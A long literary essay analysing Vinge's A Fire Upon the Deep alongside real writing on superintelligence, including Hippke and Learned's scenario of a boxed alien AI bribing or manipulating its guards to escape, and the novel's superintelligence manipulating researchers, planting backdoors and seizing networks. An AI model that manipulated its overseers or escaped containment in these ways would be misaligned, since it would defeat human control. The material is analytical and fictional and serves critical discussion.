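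By then some of the researchers have become suspicious. Johanna remembers odd things happening at the lab and that some of the people there seemed changed by the end, which suggests the Blight had begun to affect the staff as well as the machines. The researchers put the children into coldsleep aboard a cargo ship and prepare an armed frigate for as many adults as can leave. The ships are to meet in space, and the survivors, with the recipe for a countermeasure, will then call Relay for help from the Bottom of the Beyond.

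The humans think their plan is secret. The newborn knows about it, but considers what it calls their schemes beneath its notice until it discovers that critical data from the archive is aboard the frigate. It then abandons its careful timetable and finishes growing at once.

The frigate's crew know what communication would bring, so they have shut down most of the ship's sensors and don't acknowledge any signal. The Blight has no weapons on the ground, only a communications laser that couldn't melt steel at that range. It plays the laser over the hull until it finds a sensor that reports faults in the star drive. The ship must respond to these reports for the jump to succeed. The sensor sets off an interrupt, a signal that makes a computer stop what it is doing and run a short program to deal with the event. That program takes in more light from the laser, which opens a back door that the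 Blight put in the ship's code when it took over the lab's ground equipment.

The crew thought they would be safe if they didn't look, but a ship has to monitor its own engine, and the enemy was already in the code.

Vinge then denies the Blight its victory. The agents it has put aboard the frigate are less intelligent than a human because the ship's computers are too primitive for anything better. They shut down the ship's automation, but the jump has already begun. It is a mechanical process with under five milliseconds left to run, and no software can stop it. Without automatic control, the jump will destroy the ship. The Blight is nearly a light-second away and can only watch. It changes as much in a second as humans do in a thousand years, so the delay before it sees what its agents have done is like a wait of nearly a thousand years.

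This is one of the novel's better answers to the problem of the all-powerful character. The Blight is far cleverer than anyone aboard the frigate, but Vinge can let it fail without making it stupid, because light takes a fixed time to cross the distance and persuasion can't stop a mechanism that has already started.

The computer scientist John Regehr quotes this scene at length in his 2011 blog post *A Fire Upon The Deep — Retrospective and E-book*. He thinks Vinge's vision of computer security would be a better legacy than the Singularity. He is right about the security. The Blight takes control of the frigate through an attack that a programmer in 1992 could have understood, using an input nobody could switch off and a weakness planted in advance. But the Singularity does play a role in the novel, though Regehr says it doesn't. A reader who commented on the post objected that the Powers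 are post-Singularity beings, and the prologue comes even closer to the Singularity by describing a runaway growth of intelligence and timing it.

### The ship that gets away

The Blight looks at the cargo ship, decides it is unimportant and lets it go, which is a much worse mistake than losing the frigate.

Shortly before the launch, the newborn had felt all its old powers returning, but noticed that there should have been a little more in the recipes. It supposed that the missing part had been lost over billions of years, or was something left by its enemies, "if there ever were such". After the frigate's destruction, it asks itself how mere humans could have fooled it, panics and examines its own mind. It finds blind spots that someone other than the humans installed from the beginning. The archive had also held the poison that caused its fall long ago, so "two had been born here".

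The Blight destroys every copy of the poison it can find but misses the poison on the cargo ship. It concludes that the danger has passed and begins planning its rule over a thousand million star systems.

So the Blight has made the same mistake as the researchers. It grew from the recipes without knowing everything that was in them.

The prologue keeps to General Pederson's rule that people can't outthink something smarter, and few readers would have believed it if the humans had outwitted a superintelligence. Their plan works only because something else from the archive has made the Blight unable to see it. This is convenient for Vinge, but the drawback is that the heroes' one hope is now as mysterious as the villain.

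The Olsndots don't know what they are carrying either. In the first chapter, Johanna overhears her father saying that they made a monster and ran, and that it was all for nothing. Her mother answers that they have the children and that, given the dreams and "the directions we had", they are somehow carrying the answer to all the evil they started. She says this beside a patch of hull where something like grey fungus is growing, a few pages after the Blight sprouted as mould from the walls of the High Lab. Because Vinge makes the antidote look like the disease, a first-time reader has good reason to fear that the Blight has come along on the ship.

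### The war Vinge cut

In the introduction he wrote in 1993 for the annotated edition, Vinge recalled an early draft in which the Straumli Realm was an empire that released the Blight in a desperate effort to avoid losing a war, rather than by accident. Ravna was a secret agent working against it. After the catastrophe she escaped to Relay and engaged a humanoid named Yrdnalf Scrubscooey to help her find the refugees from the High Lab. Vinge wrote this version as far as the fall of Relay before realizing it was "unacceptably weak".

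Vinge then made Ravna an employee at Relay, which made the background easier to present, changed Pham into the character he is in the finished book, and rewrote all the Relay scenes. The warlike Straum survives only in passing references in his notes. In those notes, he dated the story from the birth of the Blight, at midnight on 23 June 15988, so that he could track events with calendar software.

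In a 2011 essay on the Tor/Forge Blog, Vinge estimated that the space half of the novel took about two-thirds of his revision time. He attributed much of the difficulty to a crowded genre, in which new space opera is possible "but not easy". An empire losing control of its secret weapon would have been a familiar story in that genre.

Vinge gives practical reasons for the change and doesn't mention its large effect on the theme. In the first draft, an empire facing defeat decides to take a terrible risk, and a reader could have concluded that desperate governments shouldn't be trusted with ancient weapons. In the published novel, nobody at the High Lab makes a decision like that. The researchers take a series of small steps that each look safe, with a school's worth of children on the site. The Straumers are at peace, so the disaster can't be blamed on war.

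The change also affects the Blight. As a weapon, it would have been a tool its owners lost control of, and they would still have been partly to blame for how they used it. In the novel, the Straumers never try to use it, and they don't know it exists until it has nearly finished manipulating them.

The researchers are curious, but they also expect the archive to bring them fame. Most readers will recognise their carelessness from ordinary life, which makes them easier to sympathise with than an empire. Clute, who reviewed the novel in 1992, remembers starting these pages with apprehension and "some exhilaration", though he already suspected that no good would come of the tampering. Writing about them for the 2020 edition, he describes a "dread resignation" instead.

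Tor's description of the edition with Clute's introduction says "the warring Straumli realm" uses an ancient artefact "as a weapon" and unwittingly releases a terrible power. A WorldCat library record repeats this description. The *Publishers Weekly* review that appears beside the blurb in Apple's bookshop correctly describes a human colony that experiments with ancient technology to find a path to the Transcend and releases the Blight instead. Minne (2019) also writes, in the reference article *A Fire upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge*, that the Realm unleashes the Perversion accidentally.

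The blurb may go back to a synopsis of the abandoned draft, because its warring realm closely matches Vinge's description. But it also has Ravna crash-landing with a hold full of frozen children, which she does in neither the novel nor the draft as Vinge describes it. Perhaps somebody wrote it in a hurry. Macmillan's academic catalogue has another description, in which the heroes race to recover "the weapon", which there means Countermeasure.

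### Instructions from strangers

Science fiction writers had used messages from space since at least the 1920s, and the plot of one British serial is especially similar to the High Lab story. The astronomer Fred Hoyle and the television writer John Elliot wrote *A for Andromeda*, which the BBC broadcast in seven parts in 1961. In the serial, a new radio telescope picks up a signal from the direction of the Andromeda nebula. The scientist John Fleming realizes that the signal is a computer program, with instructions for building a more advanced computer to run it. The British government builds the machine at a military base in Scotland. The machine prints instructions for making living cells, and later for a human embryo, which grows into a woman whom the scientists name Andromeda.

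As at the High Lab, each thing people build from the instructions supplies the instructions for the next, and the builders understand less each time about what they are making. The two stories differ in how people respond. Fleming grows suspicious early and protests loudly, but the authorities overrule him, even after the machine has killed a colleague, because it is so useful. Andromeda helps them shoot down a foreign missile and develops an enzyme that heals injured cells, and they sell the rights to it. In this respect the serial is closer to Vinge's abandoned draft than to his novel.

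It also ends differently. Fleming gets into the computer room and destroys the machine with an axe, and Andromeda, free of its control, burns the copies of the message. Fleming has time to stop the machine because it works over months. The Blight goes from a hidden process to a Power in seconds, and the people who suspect it can only run.

Vinge doesn't mention the serial in his introduction, and there is no evidence that he had it in mind. Anyone who asks how a distant intelligence might act through a message alone is likely to think of a machine that the receivers build.

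Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody could be certain of reading such a message safely. A simple picture or a short text is fairly safe, since the receivers can print it on paper and examine it by hand. It could then do harm only through its meaning, for example by causing panic with a threat to blow up the Sun. But a long or complex message needs a computer. If the senders had compressed it, the receivers would have to run the senders' own method for unpacking it, which takes billions of steps, too many to do by hand. Even TeX, the system that mathematicians use to typeset equations, is a full programming language, so a page of mathematics in that format could hide a virus.

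The Straumers reasoned that a library isn't a creature and can't act. That is no protection because, as Hippke and Learned argue, a message that needs a computer to read it is partly a program, and reading it means running it.

The physicist Richard Carrigan had proposed studying alien messages on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned reply with a thought experiment. A message arrives from senders who say they are friends. They have attached "the galactic library", an artificial intelligence that will learn our language and answer questions. A cautious government runs it in a sealed computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for a ten per cent increase in its computing power. That seems a fair trade, but once people accept it, they have no clear place to stop. Or the AI tells a guard that his daughter is dying and that it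 can save her. If word gets out, a movement may form to set the AI free.

They also argue that if the AI has any chance of escaping in a given period, it will get out eventually. If the chance is one per cent a year, the probability that it is still inside after *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after a century and less than one per cent after five centuries. But the argument assumes that the annual chance never falls toward zero. If the keepers improved their precautions quickly enough, the AI might never get out. They could also end the experiment after a year, using the bombs meant for that purpose.

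The High Lab had nothing like these precautions. It was remote, but the researchers lived at the site of the experiment and built the machines in the one zone that doesn't limit intelligence. The Slow Zone would have been a better prison than a box on the Moon. If the Straumers had taken a copy of the archive there and followed its recipes, they should have ended up with an ordinary computer, though they would presumably have learned much less from it.

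Hippke and Learned nevertheless "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, because they think the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large. They put no number on either, and the worst outcome they consider is human extinction, so a reader could accept every step of their argument and give the opposite advice. The Straumers would have agreed with Hippke and Learned, who cite *2001: A Space Odyssey* but nothing by Vinge.

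Vinge's name does appear in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), which discusses what might happen if a robotic probe met an alien AI more intelligent than itself. It argues that, at least in a limited formal case, the probe could not fully interpret the alien's actions, and nobody could prove in general that the probe's own actions in the encounter would be safe. The reasoning comes from work on "Vingean reflection", the problem of how one mind can reason reliably about a smarter one. The term honours Vinge's point that we can't predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, since anyone who could would be just as smart.

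## Old One and Pham Nuwen: a Power shown through a human

Old One is one of the few Powers that still deal with the Beyond. It contacts Relay for information about the Blight and the humans who released it. Relay belongs to the Vrinimi Organization, the communications company that employs Ravna Bergsndot. EBSCO's reference summary describes her as a student librarian who is happy in her job until her employers take her away from it to look after Pham Nuwen, a man who is going to work for Old One.

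Vinge doesn't narrate Old One's thoughts. The reader learns about the Power the way Ravna does, mostly by talking to Pham.

### A man made from a shipwreck

Pham remembers a life with the Qeng Ho, a fleet of interstellar merchants in the Slow Zone. Ravna first hears that he survived an ancient shipwreck, and she spends a night with him. According to SuperSummary's chapter summaries, her boss, an alien named Grondr, then tells her that Old One falsified the company's records of the wreck and tampered with the remains. It built one man from the bodies and gave him memories based on human archives. Grondr calls the result an "Emissary Device". Whenever Old One has enough bandwidth, it can take Pham over completely.

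Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry in a given time, is scarce in the Beyond. Christopher Meadows, who reviewed the annotated edition for Slashdot in 2003, compares the Known Net's capacity to that of Usenet in about 1990. He quotes a note in which Vinge reminds himself to rule out "gosh-wow 1990 LAN stuff", meaning the fast local networks of the day. Meadows thinks the limit was partly a way to keep the book from dating. The limit also constrains a Power, which has to send its mind to Relay over a link that other customers are using. A local agent who can run by himself for most of the day saves a great deal of traffic.

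The limit lets Ravna measure how much of Pham is Old One. By the morning of Grondr's call, the Power has diverted so much of Relay's equipment that it has nearly destroyed the company, which now restricts it to a single transceiver. After that, Pham is mostly on his own. Weeks later, he starts behaving oddly at a beach party. Ravna glances at her dataset, a portable computer, sees that Old One is using far more bandwidth than ever before, and concludes that the Power is back. Vinge uses the traffic through Relay much as he earlier used a ship's speed to show readers how well its machines were thinking.

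Ravna first reacts to Grondr's news with anger and fear. Underneath, she feels triumph, because she has just had eight hours of direct contact with a Power, which nobody on her home world can match.

The novel doesn't establish what Pham is until the end. *Science Fiction with Something for Everyone* (2017), a Tor.com essay on the prequel, calls him a resurrected crew member of a Qeng Ho ship. SuperSummary's analysis calls him "less a resurrected man than a fabricated vessel". This matches what Ravna believes in the middle of the book, and she tells him so in a quarrel. But when Pham is dying, what remains of Old One tells him that his memories are real, although his body is a reconstruction. Jo Walton describes him in Reactor as "patched together by a Power", which fits both the real memories and the reconstructed body.

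Ravna's evidence about Old One is weak because all of it comes from Pham Nuwen, whom Old One built, and neither she nor Pham can check his memories.

### Applied theology

Ravna has studied applied theology, the Beyond's name for the discipline of dealing with Powers. The field has better evidence than theology on Earth because Powers are known to exist, sometimes answer messages, and can do business with a company like Vrinimi. Even so, its researchers have learned only a little, mainly that Powers differ greatly from one another and that most of them soon stop dealing with lesser beings.

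Passages quoted on matt.sh include some of what Ravna knows about Powers. They may be malevolent, playful or indifferent, but almost all have better uses for their time than "exterminating cockroaches in the wild". The passage on Class Two perversions puts "lifespan" in quotation marks, a sensible caution because, from below, a Power that has died looks the same as one that has lost interest.

Ravna can use her discipline to estimate how long a Power is likely to bother with the Beyond, but not to find out what Old One wants with Pham. In roughly the same way, an insurance company can predict how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones, or what any of them is thinking.

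Applied theology also has a biased sample of Powers. Meadows's one small complaint about the novel is that nearly all its aliens, including the Powers, have too human a viewpoint. He adds that Vinge answers this in the notes, suggesting that beings without such a viewpoint probably wouldn't have much to do with those who have one. If so, applied theologists and readers will meet only the most human-like Powers. The reply is fair, and it is convenient for Vinge because he can write Old One as somebody who jokes and sulks without claiming that Powers in general do either.

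One character in the novel compares the zones to an ocean, with the peoples of the Beyond swimming far down in it. The beings at the surface are superior but can't effectively reach them, though they fish and sometimes poison the upper levels. In this comparison, Old One is fishing when it acts through Pham.

While Relay prepares to rescue the children, Ravna asks Pham to get Old One's help, because the refugee ship may be carrying a weapon against the Blight. Pham refuses. He tells her the Blight is near its maximum expansion, and that destroying it wouldn't help the people it has already absorbed. To Old One, it is a nuisance that will soon destroy itself. Ravna knows that nobody is controlling Pham at the moment, and she asks again. When he still refuses, she tells him that his Qeng Ho past is a mishmash of scraps from the archives. His confidence falters briefly, and then he scoffs and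 leaves.

Vinge gave Gizmodo a different account of the refusal. In his paraphrase, the Power compares itself to a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants. The neighbour rudely dismisses him, and the homeowner isn't willing to start a shooting match over it, so the humans will have to put up with the neighbour.

These are two separate motives. Pham says the Blight isn't worth the trouble, while the homeowner would like it stopped but is afraid of the trouble. Vinge may have been remembering his book loosely twenty years later. Either way, he explains a Power's decision with a reason anyone might give for not calling the police, and it is hard to see what else he could have done. The reader can take this reason as a translation for Ravna's benefit, because Old One is speaking to a librarian through a man.

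### The fall of Relay

The rescue ship, the *Out of Band II*, is almost ready when the Blight attacks Old One. At the beach party, Old One seizes control of Pham and speaks through him while his body convulses. It says the Vrinimi Organization is busy trying to force it off the equipment and won't believe its warnings. "See, the Blight is not a Class Two perversion," it tells Ravna. In the time it has left, it can only guess that the Blight is very old and very big, and it says, "Whatever it is, I'm being eaten alive."

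Campbell had said that nobody could write a superhuman character. In this scene Vinge has to write only what Old One can say through Pham, who is choking. The speech is short and plain. Readers don't expect eloquence from Pham in that condition, so they don't fault Vinge for making Old One sound like a frightened human being.

Powers can also be wrong about each other. Old One had put the Blight in the same category as the Known Net's newsgroups did, with the same false confidence. Old One had once nearly wrecked Relay by taking too much capacity, so when it takes even more, the company hosting it reasonably but mistakenly assumes that Old One is the danger, and spends Relay's last minutes fighting the one party trying to warn it.

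The attack on Relay is subtle and long prepared, and Ravna and her companions don't see an enemy. Relay's automation breaks down, and the gravity field fails on the Docks, the artificial landscape where they were having a party. The ground comes apart as Ravna and the two Skroderiders, the plantlike traders Blueshell and Greenstalk, run for their ship, which Old One has summoned to a nearby chasm. As they fall towards it, debris knocks Pham out of Ravna's grip, and one of the Riders catches him before they reach the airlock. Three hours later they are 150 light-years away, among thousands of other ships.

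Blueshell wants to abandon the mission. Ravna argues that their contract still stands, and that Old One's dying belief in the mission makes it more important than before. Earlier she couldn't get Old One to share her opinion, and now she relies on its opinion to support hers. The argument is weak, since the last confident judgement she heard from Old One was that the Blight didn't matter. But Old One had new information when it changed its mind, and it died getting that information.

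### Guns and radios

Just before the link broke, Old One had promised a final gift and forced something into Pham that left him unresponsive. The novel calls this godshatter, the fragments of a dying Power's mind and purposes left in a human being. A human brain in the Middle Beyond can't run Old One, so Pham has some of its intentions without most of the reasoning that produced them.

Early in the voyage Pham barely speaks. The ship may not reach Tines' World in time to save Jefri, so Ravna has the idea of sending help by radio. Her library can work out the shortest path from medieval craftsmanship to particular inventions. While she and the Riders are discussing this, Pham says his first coherent words since Relay. He tells them to give priority to guns and radios, because this worked on Canberra, a world from his past in the Slow Zone. When Ravna asks why he chose those two, he lapses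 back into silence without explaining.

There is an ordinary explanation for Pham's answer. A trader who has dealt with backward worlds would know which inventions win wars quickly, and the memories of Canberra are his rather than Old One's. But Pham has hardly managed a sentence for days when he gives a short, definite answer to a question nobody had asked him. Neither an observer nor Pham himself can tell whether the man or the godshatter is speaking.

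The reader also knows, as the crew doesn't, that the protector asking for weapons through Jefri is Steel, whose followers murdered the boy's parents. Pham's advice therefore arms the wrong side. If the godshatter is behind that advice, either Old One's plan included this or the fragments produced bad advice, and Vinge doesn't say which. A reader could judge whether a clever human strategist's plan made sense, but can only wait to see how this one turns out.

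In the next chapter Ravna finds Pham alone, and he says he feels dead, like an automaton. She tells him the story of the Gods' Doom, in which a surge in the zones killed some Powers and reduced others to human-sized minds. She means to comfort him by showing that he isn't the first, and he breaks down and grieves for Old One. An attentive reader can also learn from the story that moving a border can kill a Power, which becomes important when Pham sets off Countermeasure.

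A weakness of this technique is that an author can have a character do whatever the plot needs and attribute it to godshatter. The matt.sh reviewer finds Vinge's vagueness about his superhuman minds the most frustrating part of the book, and complains that Pham learns offstage what Countermeasure does, so the reader gets only a summary. He also attributes the vagueness to principle, since Vinge refused to invent an inner life for minds he was sure he couldn't understand.

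The complaint is justified in places, but Pham's hunches have to be ones that a man on a damaged ship can act on, so the godshatter can't rescue anyone by magic. The other characters also don't trust him automatically. Ravna keeps asking for reasons, as the reader would, and has to decide what to do when she doesn't get any.

### "A direct witness"

Vinge came to this arrangement late. In the draft he abandoned, Ravna's partner was Yrdnalf Scrubscooey instead of Pham. Yrdnalf is Flandry spelled backwards, and Dominic Flandry was Poul Anderson's interstellar secret agent, so the name was probably a joke about the spy story Vinge found himself writing.

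Pham was the change that mattered for portraying the Powers. Vinge wrote in his introduction that having Pham be "what he is" gave him "a direct witness" who could speak about the two lowest zones and about what Powers are like. He said it also gave him a romance he was able to describe.

Without Pham, the novel's humans would know about Powers only from newsgroups and lectures. A Power that appeared in person would have to talk like one, which Vinge couldn't write. Pham has had a Power inside him but can describe it only in human words, so Vinge can have him say as much or as little about it as the plot needs. Pham also grew up with the Slow Zone's technology, so other characters have to explain the Beyond to him, which also explains it to the reader.

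Vinge also realized that the flight to Tines' World must take many months, but he had written only a few scenes aboard the ship. In his notes he called the gaps "Lost Times", and he filled them with short retrospective summaries. He found this easy and thought it improved both the characters and the credibility of the plot. The summaries suit Pham especially well, because he needs long stretches when nobody watches him closely while his mind slowly sorts through the remains of a god.

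### Are superior minds unknowable?

All this rests on the claim that a human can't know a much better mind from the inside, and perhaps can't know it at all. Vinge made a strong version of this claim in 1993, when he described an opaque wall across the future. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the idea wandered too much to test it, so in 1998 he arranged a debate, which he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, and Vinge answered the 13 who did. Anyone could then join in for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

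Vinge softened his position under questioning. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), he claimed only that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if progress continues for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson had already reported, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he didn't literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". In 2011 Vinge still told Ottinger that the consequences of superhuman intelligence are "essentially unknowable", though the run-up to it is not.

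The two phrases have very different implications for applied theology, Ravna's profession. It is a fraud if Powers are unknowable, but merely difficult if they are only less understandable than anything before them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted even the milder version. In a reply to Vinge, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes at length in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably start a wave of colonisation that spread in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also predicted that if there were several competing superintelligences, we could learn something about their behaviour from economics.

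His most ambitious argument was about values. A superintelligence would have the technology to make the world conform to its wishes, so its values would determine what the world became. Humans would create the first one, or become it, and could influence those values. Predicting the future would therefore require working out what its builders are likely to want, which leaves a fairly small number of candidates. Bostrom called each of these an attractor, a state that contains as much as possible of whatever a given value counts as good. Matter in the colonised region would gradually be arranged into that state.

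Bostrom's argument depends on creators knowing how to put their values into what they create, and he wrote as though this were the easy part. The High Lab is a good counterexample to that step. The researchers wanted knowledge and fame, but the Blight's purposes came from a five-billion-year-old archive that they didn't understand. Anyone who had studied the Straumers' values to predict what they were building would have got it completely wrong.

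Even if we knew what a superintelligence valued, we could predict its actions only in outline. If it wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, we would expect it to rearrange matter for that purpose, but we wouldn't know what the result would look like, and a novelist would have to describe it.

The argument from physics is stronger. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, agreed that predictions would become less reliable, but thought it ridiculous to claim that none would be useful, since we can at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid. One contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* remarked that anyone who took off beyond our view would still have to protect their physical necessities. The novel constantly relies on this kind of reasoning. Everyone in the Beyond knows that a Power can't come down to the Bottom and remain a Power,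 even though nobody there knows what a Power will want.

Hal Finney, who had calculated how fast the zones were shrinking, wrote on the list that we might be like ants to these minds, but that ants successfully predict some human behaviour. He is right, but the comparison also shows the limits of such predictions. Ants that follow a trail to a kitchen are in effect predicting, fairly well, where people drop sugar, but they can't predict that those people will buy ant powder.

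Yampolskiy gives a short proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He starts from Vinge's point that anyone who could predict a smarter mind exactly would be just as smart. A person who could predict a superintelligence would therefore be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof is weaker than it looks. It applies only to someone who can predict every decision, so it doesn't rule out predicting most of them, or the easy ones. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. The proof also leaves out speed. A person who needed a year to work out what a machine would decide in a second could reproduce its decisions and still be much less intelligent. The argument fails for Vinge's weak superhumanity, which is a mind like ours running very fast. It works better for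 the strong kind, though the definition of strong superhumanity nearly contains the conclusion.

Yampolskiy doesn't claim much more than this. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take, even when we know its final goals, and he grants that we can still do better than chance. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win, but not which move it would make next. That is compatible with most of what Bostrom said, because Bostrom was predicting results and Yampolskiy denies that we can predict the steps. Similarly, the godshatter's purpose, to stop the Blight, becomes fairly clear, but nobody can say why that requires guns and radios.

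Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that expected surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. He proposes measuring surprise by how much an observer's beliefs change. The novel shows why the rule of thumb fails. Suppose Ravna thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a given Power will ignore a request. If it ignores her, her surprise is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. If it helps, her surprise is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, a little under half a bit, compared with one bit for a coin toss. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar for any Power that mostly ignores people. Such a Power can be a million times cleverer than Ravna and still surprise her less, on average, than a coin toss, because she needs to predict whether it will pay attention.

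The people of the Beyond are fairly good at predicting how Powers behave. They know that most Powers have no use for them, and they have a reasonable idea of what happens when one does. One message on the Net warns every advanced civilisation nearby to expect about thirteen years of danger from the new perversion. In the weeks before the attack on Relay, the Blight's expansion slowed to the limits that experts had predicted. This was consistent with an ordinary perversion or with something imitating one, but the Vrinimi Organization relaxed enough to think about the commercial value of the refugee ship.

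## The Blight in the Beyond: conquest seen from outside

The experts who predicted the Blight's limits relied on a general theory of Class Two perversions. According to a Known Net message quoted on matt.sh, every such perversion involves a deformed Power that creates "symbiotic structures" in the High Beyond. The Power stays in the Transcend and acts through those structures. The experts were wrong to put the Blight in this class, but it does work in roughly this way, because the zones prevent its mind from running in the Beyond. Anything that acts for it there is less intelligent than it is, and the difference grows with depth.

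The Blight's agents give the characters an enemy they can meet. Nobody aboard the *Out of Band II* could outthink the Blight, but the crew can refuse a message, escape an ambush or outrun a warship. Vinge also doesn't have to invent superhuman thoughts for an agent about as clever as a person, and he can keep the mind giving the orders out of sight.

### Packets, authorities, bodies and ships

The Blight spreads fastest over the communication links between civilisations. According to an urgent warning on the Net, it has captured most of Arbitration Arts, an organisation in the High Beyond, using "sapient Net packets", pieces of network traffic that can think. The packets disabled the organisation's defences, and the converted parts then destroyed uninfected parts. Observers flying through the area saw several "stellifications", or objects turned into stars.

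The warning's author tells anyone who has received such packets from Arbitration Arts in the last thousand seconds (about seventeen minutes) to discard them at once. The author says any site that has already processed them must be physically destroyed, along with every site on its local network, and admits that this means destroying solar systems.

Those who survive the first thirty hours or so can protect themselves by refusing High Beyond protocols, or at least by routing all messages through the Middle Beyond and having them translated down into a local trade language and back up again. This should work because machines in the Middle Beyond aren't good enough to run a very intelligent packet. Translation also keeps a message's meaning but discards its exact form, where a hostile program would hide. The result is plain text, which, as Hippke and Learned argued about messages from space,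 can do harm only through its meaning.

The warning could itself be a serious danger. It calls for strangers to blow up solar systems, and anyone who wanted to do enormous damage with little effort could have written it. A site that has just received a suspicious packet has very little time to check whether the warning is genuine.

Defending against the packets also makes the network less efficient, so even civilisations that keep the Blight out lose much of the advantage of living near the Top of the Beyond. In a later post, Sandor Arbitration Intelligence, a military corporation that follows the Blight closely, reports that the Blight's automatic agents have tried to break into virtually every node at the Top. The High Network, it says, has fallen back on protocols hardly more efficient than those used lower down.

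The Blight also takes over local authorities and keeps using their names. After it captured Arbitration Arts, the organisation advertised communications services, which the warning calls a deadly trick. Straumli Realm sends out propaganda after the Blight conquers it. Other civilisations already have links to such places and are used to dealing with them, so a captured authority can reach people who would never open a message from a stranger. It is also hard to distinguish from a free one at a distance, and the warning uses the careful wording "the site identifying itself as" Arbitration Arts.

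The Blight also uses the people who live under these authorities as instruments. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling, it can take over the mind and body of almost any intelligent being in the Beyond. Machines lose far more ability than brains do as they descend through the zones, so a captured person keeps roughly human intelligence at depths where no computer can match it. Conquered populations may be the best equipment the Blight can get in the lower Beyond.

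The novel never establishes what the Blight's control is like for most of its victims. One outsider, who admits to not knowing how complete that control is, guesses that there may be no self-aware minds left among the conquered races, "only billions of teleoperated devices". Pham's remark that the Blight has "absorbed" people is no better informed, because he was repeating Old One's opinion at a time when Old One misunderstood the Blight.

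The same speaker says, more convincingly, that the Blight needs something from everyone else that it can't yet take. Otherwise, it would have no reason to send propaganda.

Near the Bottom, where its other methods work badly, the Blight relies on a fleet. Sandor's post, which hur.st reproduces in full, gives the timing. The Blight has spent most of a year searching the Top of the Beyond and the Low Transcend, stealing archives and murdering at least three Powers. The search suddenly stops about two thousand seconds before the *Out of Band II* escapes from Harmonious Repose, a stop on its way to Tines' World. Less than six hours later, a silent fleet begins to gather and sets off after the ship.

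Sandor concludes that the Blight hadn't known about the ship until then and assembled the fleet from whatever forces were closest. The ships are probably badly suited to the depths, but Sandor still expects them to be stronger than anything else that could get there in time. The heroes have a head start on a superintelligence because it had to act quickly with the ships it had nearby.

### A dozen posts from strangers

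After the prologue, the novel never returns to the Blight's point of view. The reader follows its conquests largely through messages on the Known Net. Meadows counts about a dozen, usually at the ends of chapters, from sources that range from reliable to mysterious. Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999) describes the Net as remarkably similar to the newsgroups of Usenet, the discussion network of the early internet. Jo Walton, who read the novel before she ever went online, writes in Reactor that she recognised Usenet from it immediately and already knew how to behave there.

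Each post begins with a header, as on Usenet. The header on Sandor's post lists the ship that received it, the language it came through, the newsgroups it went to and the date, which is 8.15 days after the fall of Sjandra Kei. The sender's name comes with a note on how far to trust it. Sandor's identifies it as a known corporation and adds that "if this is a masquerade, somebody is living dangerously." The translation software also marks uncertain translations, for example by putting "implication?" in brackets after "analysis".

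The people of the Beyond call this network the Net of a Million Lies, and they have a proverb that it didn't get the name for nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It's Not Called the Net of a Million Lies for Nothing* (2025) quotes the proverb more than thirty years after the novel was published, when Usenet's heyday was long over. Nobody on the Net can be sure who is writing, or even what species they belong to.

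Sandor's partial remedy is to collect messages over several routes that share no intermediate node, so that an enemy would have to tamper with all of them in the same way. If an enemy controlled one route in ten, it would control all three routes in a set only once in a thousand cases. But that assumes the routes are independent, which is doubtful when the enemy has attacked nearly every node at the Top. Sandor also points out that its method can't detect lies that were in a message from the start.

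The Net posts let Vinge describe a superhuman campaign without explaining it. Each correspondent sees only a small part and reasons about it with a limited mind, so any mistakes belong to the correspondent. The reader has to infer the Blight's size from the variety of people it frightens. Walton writes in *Complicated Simplicity* (Reactor, 2017) that where a lesser writer would bring in a man with a gun, Vinge has the Blight destroy something big. Much of that destruction happens thousands of light years from the main characters, and they and the reader hear about it through the Net.

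The posts also give Vinge a convenient way to tell the reader the plot. In a part of its message labelled as speculation, Sandor guesses that the Blight existed long ago and that somebody defeated it with a defence program that spread across the network. It thinks the Straumers found a forgotten archive and started up both the Blight and its enemy, and that the enemy then fled to depths where no Power would think of looking. The prologue shows that this is very nearly right, which is impressive and perhaps implausible for a deduction from public traffic.

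A commenter on Meadows's review says Sandor is based on Henry Spencer, a respected Usenet contributor who posted from a machine called utzoo in the University of Toronto's zoology department. That would explain why Sandor writes from "the Zoo". Another commenter recalls Spencer joking that his mother had bookmarked all of Sandor's appearances in her copy. Meadows had heard that Vinge based some posts on well-known Usenet cranks, but found no proof of it in Vinge's notes.

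Readers differ on how hard it is to tell the accurate posts from the inaccurate ones. One Slashdot commenter found it easy to see which were on the right track. The matt.sh reviewer thinks that about three in five of the characters' guesses are correct, and that people get confused about the plot because these are mixed with wrong ones. The difficulty probably depends on whether one has read the book before, because the most accurate correspondent on the Net looks like the least reliable.

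### The case against humanity

Before the reader can judge that correspondent, a theory spreads on the Net that the Blight travels through humans and may even have created them for that purpose, and some of the others act on it. Calling themselves the Alliance for the Defense, they destroy Sjandra Kei, the largest human civilisation in the Beyond and Ravna's home, while she can only watch from the ship.

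The theory has some basis. Humans opened the archive, and a human civilisation was the first to fall. Later, a ship with humans aboard fights its way out of Harmonious Repose, and a report from there apparently implies that the ship belongs to the Blight.

But all of this is equally likely if humans were simply the Blight's first victims, because any species that opened the archive would have been involved from the beginning. The evidence therefore gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

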